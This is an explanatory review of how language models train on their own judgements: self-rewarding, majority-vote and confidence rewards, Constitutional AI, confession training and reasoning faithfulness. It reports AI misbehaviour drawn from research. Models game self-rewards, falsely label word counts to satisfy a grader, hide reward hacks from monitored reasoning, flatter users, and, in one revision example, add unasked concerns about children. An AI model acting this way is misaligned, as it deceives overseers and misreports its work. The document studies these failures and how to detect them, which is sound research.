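$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

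where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Nothing in the formula measures quality. If the judge put the two answers in the wrong order, training pushes the model just as hard towards the worse one.

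### Written judgements as rewards

The best-known version of the loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each new request and grade each one out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model graded every answer three times, and the reward was the average:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}.$$

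Yuan and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. They ran two rounds of self-training, on 3,964 and then 6,942 pairs. To evaluate the results, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1.0 |
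| After one round | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, and the model also became a slightly better judge. But its answers more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 requests. Maths and reasoning improved less than other subjects, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

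The loop also relied on a lot of outside information. Before self-training, the model learned from 3,200 requests and answers written by people, and from 1,630 example gradings that agreed with human rankings. Those gradings raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, compared with a gain of 3 points from self-training. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. Another prompt, which described the five grades as levels of quality instead of points to add up, gave only 26.6% agreement before the model had seen any example gradings. Yuan and colleagues could only discover this by comparing the model's scores with human rankings. They also used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare successive versions during training and decide when to stop.

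### Agreement as a reward

A model can also produce rewards without reading its answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer $\hat y$ takes the place of the answer key:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=\hat y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This uses self-consistency as a training signal, and whether it helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote. The table shows how the share of right answers to three questions changes with each round. The wrong answers to the second question are all the same, while those to the third are split equally among ten values.

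| Question | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 30% right, one common error | 30% | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% right, scattered errors | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |

The model starts with 30% accuracy on each of the last two questions, but training makes it much worse on one and much better on the other. It improves on the question with scattered errors because the right answer wins the vote with 30%, when no wrong answer has more than 7%. A benchmark average can hide such a decline. Average accuracy over the first two questions rises from 45% to 49%, even though the model almost stops giving the right answer to the second.

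Later work describes the same danger. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer to a complex problem can reflect a systematic error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how an external check with a tool can correct the error.

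In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the benefits usually outweighed the losses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA's science questions. The model trained on the test questions without their answers. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the model had not just memorised its answers to particular questions.

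Zuo and colleagues found that a model can become more accurate than the majority vote it started with. After training on a set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's single answers were over 20 points more accurate than its original majority vote. Training on some questions must have improved its answers to others, changing some of the votes. If training on one question never affected another, the model would have ended up giving its original majority answer every time, and its accuracy could not have exceeded that of the original vote.

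Some of that practice probably taught the models to finish their answers. Before training, the smaller model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. Since it did so badly on the easiest problems, difficulty is unlikely to have been its main obstacle. Its answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. Accuracy on the hardest problems, where the model was more likely to lack the necessary knowledge, rose only to 39.2%.

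Zuo and colleagues also asked why training worked on AIME problems, where the vote was initially right only 37% of the time. They calculated that 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because most answers were wrong and differed from the winning answer, so they correctly received 0. But a high share of correct rewards doesn't show that training reinforces right answers. If the right answer is 7, and a model's ten answers include 5 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers, then seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the wrong answer, 5. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would be 90% correct and teach the model nothing. Wrong votes like this do little harm at first, since the model rarely solved those problems anyway, but useful learning has to come from questions where the vote is right.

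### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, needs neither written grades nor a vote. It rewards an answer according to how confidently the model predicted its tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens, the reward is

$$u=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_i(j)\big),$$

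where $p_i(j)$ is the probability that the model gave token $j$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each has a probability of 25% scores 0. If one token has 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 0.43, and with 97% and 1% each it is 2.1. A confident mistake therefore earns as much as an equally confident right answer.

Zhao and colleagues compared this reward with rewards for agreement and for correct answers. With each, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 maths problems, then tested it on maths and programming.

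| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Reasoning about code (%) | Writing code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 23.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 34.1 | 8.5 |
| Agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 29.9 | 8.6 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 41.6 | 15.3 |

On maths, rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding confidence worked nearly as well. Rewarding confidence worked best on programming, which the training problems did not cover. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to the longer, more explicit reasoning that the confidence reward encouraged.

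After ten training steps, the model trained with the confidence reward scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly above its final scores. It could not have learned much new mathematics in so few steps. A smaller Qwen model rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Much of its improvement must have come from learning to respond properly to a question.

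### Sharpening

No amount of self-training can add information that the model and its training questions don't contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards the answers that the model itself rates most highly. A perfectly sharpened model would always give

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x),$$

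the answer with the highest self-reward. This can be useful because a model can easily score an answer but may have great difficulty finding the one that would score highest. Training does the searching in advance, so that the model no longer has to generate and compare many answers to every new question.

The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Huang and colleagues had seven models write 50 answers to each question on six tasks and pick the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, which can produce a less probable answer overall.

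Reinforcement learning usually combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)/\beta}.$$

With the log-probability reward and $\beta=1$, this squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%. Accuracy rises if the first answer is right and falls if either of the others is. The same formula gives the doubling in the voting example, with a reward of 1 for the winning answer and $\beta=1.44$.

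If a model gives an answer zero probability, training leaves it at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare answer is unlikely to appear in training. If a model gives a particular answer once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8% of batches of eight attempts will contain it. Huang and colleagues prove that training on the best of several samples works when the original model gives enough probability to the answers that score highest under its self-reward. Reinforcement learning can relax this condition by deliberately exploring unusual answers. Even when exploration finds a good answer, the self-reward still has to score it above the alternatives. The theory assumes that the answers a model is most confident in are worth finding, which is true of only some tasks.

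### Comparison with correct labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful comparison of self-generated and correct labels. It uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

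Each model wrote eight answers to a puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the standard setting, an answer counted as right if the model judged it correct at least 60% of the time, and as wrong if the model judged it incorrect at least 60% of the time. The program discarded all other answers and made DPO pairs from the ones it kept. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its answers for up to four rounds, and each pair consisted of an answer it had rejected and the revision it then accepted. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests used puzzles with two to eight.

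| Model | Before training (%) | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

The figures for Gemma models trained on their own verdicts come from the best of four acceptance thresholds, and identifying that threshold requires an answer key. The other three thresholds lowered the 1B model's accuracy.

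Three rounds of training on the same puzzles raised the 4B model's accuracy to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. A round on the easy puzzles followed by one on puzzles with four or five people raised it to 44.8%. With correct labels in both of those rounds, accuracy was 53.3%.

Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points between training on self-generated labels and training on correct ones. The upper figure comes from comparing one round of self-training (40.7%) with two rounds of training on correct labels (53.3%). With equal numbers of rounds, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. In both cases, training on the model's own verdicts produced about 62% of the improvement that correct labels did. This share varies between models and was only 16% for Qwen2.5 7B.

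Correct labels helped most in the second round. When the 4B model trained first on its own verdicts and then on correct labels for the harder puzzles, it also reached 53.3%, so starting with its own verdicts did not lower its score. In the opposite order, it reached at most 48.0%.

The 12B model's 52.8% is the strongest result for self-generated labels, because the difference from the 53.6% reached with correct labels is within the noise. But revision also gave the self-labelled model new and often better answers to learn from, while the model with correct labels learned only from its first attempts. Combining revision with correct labels might have widened the difference again.

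Qi and colleagues tested the models as judges, and the results help explain why size mattered. Each model judged 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The 4B model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, a small difference that could be increased by collecting 16 verdicts per answer and applying a threshold. The 1B model accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so its verdicts contained almost no information about which answers were right. After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Self-training had improved its judgement as well as its answers, but later rounds still added little, as in Song and colleagues' filtering experiments.

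Sharpening would account for this. Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model became more consistent on puzzles it could already solve but learned to solve few new ones.

Gains were smaller on realistic tasks. Qi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples from a broad collection of reasoning questions, including proofs and science questions whose answers a program could not check.

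| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
| Maths with tables | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

Doubling the number of examples to 40,000 brought little further benefit and slightly lowered Gemma's scores on two benchmarks. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models could not reliably recognise flaws in plausible solutions to open-ended questions. Sharpening also had less room to improve accuracy than it did on the puzzles. Before training, Gemma 3 4B solved 93.8% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 32 attempts, 18 points above its single-attempt accuracy. The difference on the puzzles was 47 points.

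### Collapse and reward gaming

Longer training gives a model more opportunity to learn how to earn its reward without answering correctly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded models for agreement among their own answers and at first found gains comparable to those from rewarding correct answers. With further training, the models could start to favor consistency over correctness, which put them at risk of collapse. For example, a model that answered "1" to every question would always earn the full reward because its answers would all agree.

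Models can also game a confidence reward. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to calculate the reward. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to append to its answers a different problem that it had already solved. This extra text was easy to predict, which raised the reward, but accuracy collapsed. Recalculating confidence with the current model at each step prevented this in their experiments.

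Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) seem to give the opposite advice in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained four models on the models' own verdicts about how safely they had answered requests, and used GPT-5 to assess the results. Three models improved over three rounds, but Llama 3.2 3B's share of acceptable answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time before training and 44.4% afterwards.

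To find out how accurate the verdicts had to be, Zhu and colleagues deliberately changed some of those that Llama 3.1 8B had made:

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in acceptable answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (verdicts unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Self-training stopped helping at around 80% agreement with GPT-5, but this threshold will differ between models and tasks. About 90% of the model's initial answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

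In this experiment, a fixed judge was safer. Both versions started from 72.1% agreement and had the same first round. After that, the share of acceptable answers fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the model, and by another 0.1 points when a frozen copy did the judging. Updating the judge let early errors distort later judgements.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. A frozen judge can't deteriorate, but its flaws stay the same, and a model that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit them. Zhu and colleagues stopped after three rounds of DPO, while Zhao and colleagues' model exploited its frozen scorer after about 100 updates, with new answers generated after each one. An updated judge's flaws can change during training, which makes them harder to exploit, but the judge can also get worse along with the model.

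Other controls can delay a collapse:

- **Staying close to the original model.** Zhao and colleagues got the best accuracy with a moderate penalty for drift.
- **Protecting the judge.** Zhu and colleagues weakened the parts of each update that would have changed the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. Llama 3.2 3B then finished with 84.4% acceptable answers instead of 45.4%, though this was still below its starting point.
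- **Stopping early or ordering the questions by difficulty.** *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposes both. Timing the stop by accuracy requires an answer key.
- **Watching the votes.** *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the lead changes. Neither measure needs an answer key, but on their own they would miss a question where the same wrong answer leads from the beginning and steadily gains votes.

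Using feedback from other models addresses the problem of shared errors more directly, though the training is then no longer closed-loop self-training. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models from different companies answered in turn, and the last saw the others' answers before giving its own. All three then trained on their own answers, with larger updates for answers that were less predictive of the final answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three maths benchmarks.

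### Self-judged rewards in a released model

Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, learned partly from its own judgements. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), programs and answer keys supplied the rewards for tasks with checkable results, such as maths and coding. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers using written criteria, and these comparisons determined the reward.

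Moonshot tied this judge to outside information. It first trained the judge on collections of preferences between answers. People wrote some of the criteria for particular kinds of request, and other criteria were meant to discourage reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also kept updating the judge with results from the checkable tasks, so that real successes and failures continued to influence its verdicts.

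This gives the judge a firmer basis than training only on its own judgements would, but it helps only indirectly with tasks whose answers can't be checked, where help is most needed. Learning which proofs and programs work may help a model evaluate text more carefully, but it doesn't teach the model which of two stories people would rather read. For that, the judge still depends on the human preferences and criteria it was given.

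## When does self-critique make a model better aligned?

Self-critique can make a model better aligned when the model has learned what people want but its outputs don't yet reflect it. It helps less when people have not decided what they want, and it can do harm when the model has learned the wrong standard. The effect depends on whether the model's judgement contains an alignment signal, meaning information that moves its outputs towards what people intended. Someone has to measure that movement independently of the model.

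A model can catch some of its own arithmetic mistakes. If it multiplies two numbers incorrectly, it can divide the product by one of them and find that the result doesn't equal the other. Mistaken moral values may not produce any such conflict. A model that treats flattery as kindness will write a flattering reply, then rate it highly for the same reason. There may also be no reference answer to check the reply against, because people disagree about what a good reply is or can't fully describe it in advance.

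### Three kinds of value error

Self-critique most easily fixes errors where the model already knows the standard but did not apply it, because a prompt to apply it is enough. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app. When asked what was harmful about its reply, it wrote that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal, and its revised reply advised against hacking.

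In other cases the standard is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks for an honest opinion of a poem they will read at a funeral the next day, and the model replies that the second verse is weak. When the model critiques its reply for kindness, it judges the remark hurtful and removes it. It then critiques the new version for honesty, judges it misleading, and puts the remark back. More rounds can't settle whether the remark should stay, so the final reply depends on which principle the model applied last. The person could settle it by saying whether they still want to change the poem, but that would be external feedback.

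The standard a model uses to judge itself can also be wrong. Suppose training has taught a model that agreeing with people is helpful, and a user shows it a business plan that assumes every customer will buy again each month. The model praises the plan. When asked to make its reply more helpful, it adds more praise, so the critique makes the reply worse even though it worked as designed. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), models can become overly agreeable when the preference signal in training is too strong.

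The filtering formula for right and wrong answers also applies here. Suppose people want frank replies, and a model writes 60 frank replies and 40 flattering ones. The model then discards the replies it judges poor.

| Standard the model applies | Frank replies accepted | Flattering replies accepted | Frank share of accepted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers frankness | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Ignores frankness | 60% | 60% | 60% |
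| Prefers flattery | 40% | 80% | 43% |

If the acceptance rates stayed the same, a second round of writing and filtering would raise the 75% to 86% and lower the 43% to 27%. The replies would have improved by the model's own standard in both cases.

### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful replies. They started with a model that human feedback had trained to be helpful but not harmless, so it readily answered dangerous requests. In the first stage, the model criticised and revised its own replies:

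1. The model answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. It criticised its reply according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. One principle asked for ways in which the reply was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal.
3. It rewrote the reply in light of the critique.
4. It repeated the last two steps, each time with a newly drawn principle, until it had written four revisions.

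The researchers did this for 182,831 prompts. They then trained a fresh model, which had only learned to predict text, to imitate the revisions. They mixed in ordinary helpful replies so the model would stay useful.

The second stage used comparisons instead of written critiques:

1. The newly trained model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt.
2. A feedback model read both and estimated the probability that each was better according to a principle, such as which reply was less harmful.
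3. A preference model learned to predict these judgements, along with human judgements about which replies were more helpful.
4. Reinforcement learning then made replies with high scores from the preference model more likely.

The feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, it usually stated a choice in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues kept these probabilities between 40% and 60% to reduce the influence of any single verdict. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

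This second stage used a feedback model separate from the assistant, and its preference model also learned from human comparisons, so the stage was not strictly closed-loop self-training. The first stage comes closer to intrinsic self-correction, although the written principles gave the model information beyond the original request.

### What the revisions improved

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models trained only on human feedback, so the scores were partly independent of the model's own judgement. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made smaller changes. The researchers warn that their preference models are less well calibrated at high scores, so the later gains are less certain.

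The starting conditions strongly favoured revision because the prompts came from attempts to provoke harmful replies and the original model usually gave them, leaving few good replies that revision could make worse. When most first replies are already acceptable, as they may be for ordinary requests, the same loop could worsen more replies than it improves.

In one of the paper's examples, a good reply got worse as the model kept revising it. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the model's first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In its second critique, the model called this reply perfect. By the fourth, it was objecting that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children. In the last revision, the model no longer pointed out that stealing is illegal.

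The critiques also mattered less than the method's design suggests. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revised replies were generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when told to rewrite a reply without criticising it first. Most of the benefit probably came from asking for a harmless version rather than from finding a particular fault. Bilal and colleagues also found that, in maths, rewriting solutions without a critique produced nearly all of the improvement.

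After the second stage, crowdworkers compared the assistants in conversations they wrote themselves. They judged the Constitutional AI assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback, including one trained on human labels of harm. Since people made these comparisons, a model's preference for its own outputs cannot explain the result.

The comparison was not quite even, however, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a reply that explained the assistant's objections over an equally harmless one that avoided the subject. Earlier workers, whose labels had trained the rival assistant, were not told this, and their choices probably rewarded evasive replies. Part of the difference may therefore come from clearer instructions about what people wanted rather than better judgement by the AI.

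Too much training against the preference model made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. The researchers reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. They could do so because they had read the replies and saw that the higher-scoring ones were not what they wanted.

### What people supplied

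Constitutional AI removed human labels of harm but kept a lot of other human information:

| Source | Amount | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | 16 for each stage | Which standards to apply |
| Worked examples in the prompts | A small set | How to write a critique, a revision or a comparison |
| Harmful prompts written by people | 42,496 | Situations in which a model might cause harm |
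| Human comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | A reason not to refuse everything |
| Text used in pretraining | Not stated | What words such as "unethical" mean |

The principles contain very little text, and using more of them did not noticeably raise the harmlessness scores. This suggests that they mostly selected a standard the model had already learned from human writing. An instruction to remove racist content would not help a model that had no concept of racism. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says the company expects Claude models to reason with human concepts by default, given the role of human text in their training.

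In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic announced that it was replacing a list of separate principles with a much longer document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Claude uses this document to produce material that can be used to train later versions, including conversations in which the document might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies.

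The model therefore produces both examples and judgements, while people at Anthropic write the standard. The separation is incomplete because Anthropic asked earlier Claude models, as well as outside experts, for comments on the document. The announcement does not report how closely Claude's rankings match people's.

The constitution also partly accounts for the possibility that a model's standard is wrong. It generally places human oversight above the model's own ethics, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Self-critique can't reliably reveal these flaws, since the model would judge itself by the same values. People therefore need to be able to inspect and correct the model's behaviour, even when the model considers it ethical.

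### Is moral self-correction superficial?

A simpler approach is to tell a model to avoid harm, without retraining it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using three experiments on models trained with human feedback. They found strong evidence that the models could avoid harmful outputs when instructed to. This ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with model size and more training on human feedback.

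Ganguli and colleagues attribute the result to large models' ability to follow instructions and to the complex ideas these models have learned, such as stereotyping and discrimination. The term "self-correction" therefore somewhat overstates the result. The instruction specifies which standard to apply, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model would have detected a problem without it.

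*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that moral self-correction is superficial, because models can follow an instruction such as "please do not be biased" without recognising what is wrong with their output. Models failed to detect some toxic phrases, and they sometimes revised a reply by adding text instead of fixing the problem. Their internal activity also did not change in the way one would expect from a deeper correction. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that models made poor use of external feedback about moral problems.

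*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that self-correction is superficial, but argues that the instructions still work because they draw on knowledge the model already has. This fits the wifi example and explains how Bai and colleagues got better replies from inaccurate critiques.

A superficial improvement can still benefit the person reading a reply. A reply without a slur is better than one with it, regardless of what happened inside the model. However, while an instruction about bias can make the wording of a whole reply more careful, it gives little protection against faults it doesn't cover.

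### Training models to confess

A self-judgement can be useful even if it does not improve the answer, because it can alert someone to a fault. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties.

During training, a separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty and completeness, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated on a task would therefore receive a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it.

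In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee. It then labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" whether or not the count was right. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. It could evidently identify the requirement and check its letter against it, but labelling the sentences was an easier way to satisfy a grader.

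On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. The share of violations that went unreported must be higher than this, unless the model broke an instruction every time. For example, if it broke an instruction in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

OpenAI also tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The weak grader rated the answers as increasingly accurate, while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

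This is encouraging because it suggests self-reports can stay honest even as the behaviour they describe gets worse. But almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Confessions, like self-critique, therefore work best when the model has learned the standard. A model that treats flattery as helpful, for example, would not report it as a violation.

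Confessions report bad behaviour without preventing it, so they are also not a form of self-correction. OpenAI tested the method with relatively little computing power and data, and describes it as a proof of concept.

### When reports become less honest

Without such training, a model's account of its reasoning can be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes a test that needs no answer key. Researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments must have defended a false answer.

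The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one of the production models. It was much lower in models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The test detects only a systematic preference for yes or no, so a low rate does not mean the written reasoning is complete.

Training can also make a model less open about what it is doing. Google released evidence of this in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the model's safety work. The model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which the reward also depended on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

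During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the model mentioned fewer of its hacks in the first run because the reward depended on its reasoning.

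If the 26% increase reflects the true number of hacks, a model that started with 100 hacks would end with 126. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the model's reasoning to detect hacking would see a drop of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

OpenAI's confession training rewards an admission without changing the reward for the answer. In Google's run, by contrast, mentioning a hack could lower the reward, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it. A self-critique loop has the same weakness if it trains a model to produce reasoning that its own judge approves of.

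### Judging safety research

Alignment research has no answer key, and AI companies hope to automate more of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

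The researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only these preferences, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

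The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, a score can easily be off by 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

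Some of the models' errors were systematic. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this too much weight when comparing two proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Someone guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Across models, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

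When a judge does worse than guessing, its verdicts contain information but tend to favor the worse option, like those of the model that prefers flattery. If Fable 5 had used these verdicts to revise its own proposals, the revisions would probably have answered the question more closely but lost some of what the researchers valued.

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal leads to useful research. A commenter on LessWrong also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used little computation and had no web search. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and improved with more effort. But most of the other models did not improve consistently when they reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning alone does not give a model the standard it lacks.

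### Telling an alignment signal from an amplified bias

A rise in the model's own scores cannot distinguish the two, because selection inflates those scores even when the judge is fair. A better test uses cases that call for opposite responses. Suppose a model assesses 100 sound business plans and 100 with a serious flaw that the experimenters added. Before self-critique, it approves 80 of the sound plans and criticises 60 of the flawed ones. Afterwards, it approves 95 of the sound plans and criticises 45 of the flawed ones.

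In both cases the model is right 140 times out of 200, so its average accuracy has not changed and it has only become more agreeable. If the figures had risen to 90 and 70, the model would have become better at telling the plans apart, which would be evidence of an alignment signal. Tests of harmlessness need the same balance, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of only dangerous requests.

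Planting the flaws matters because independent judges can share the model's bias. People who like praise may rate flattering replies higher, just as Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers seem to have rewarded evasive ones. A test of self-reports also has to compare them with what the model did. Google's analysis was informative because it checked the solutions, as well as the reasoning, for signs of hacking.

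Some biases can be detected without human labels. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, even though order has no bearing on quality. Presenting a model's reply as someone else's can similarly reveal self-attribution bias. Passing such tests is much weaker evidence about bias than failing them, because a model that consistently prefers flattery will do so in any order.

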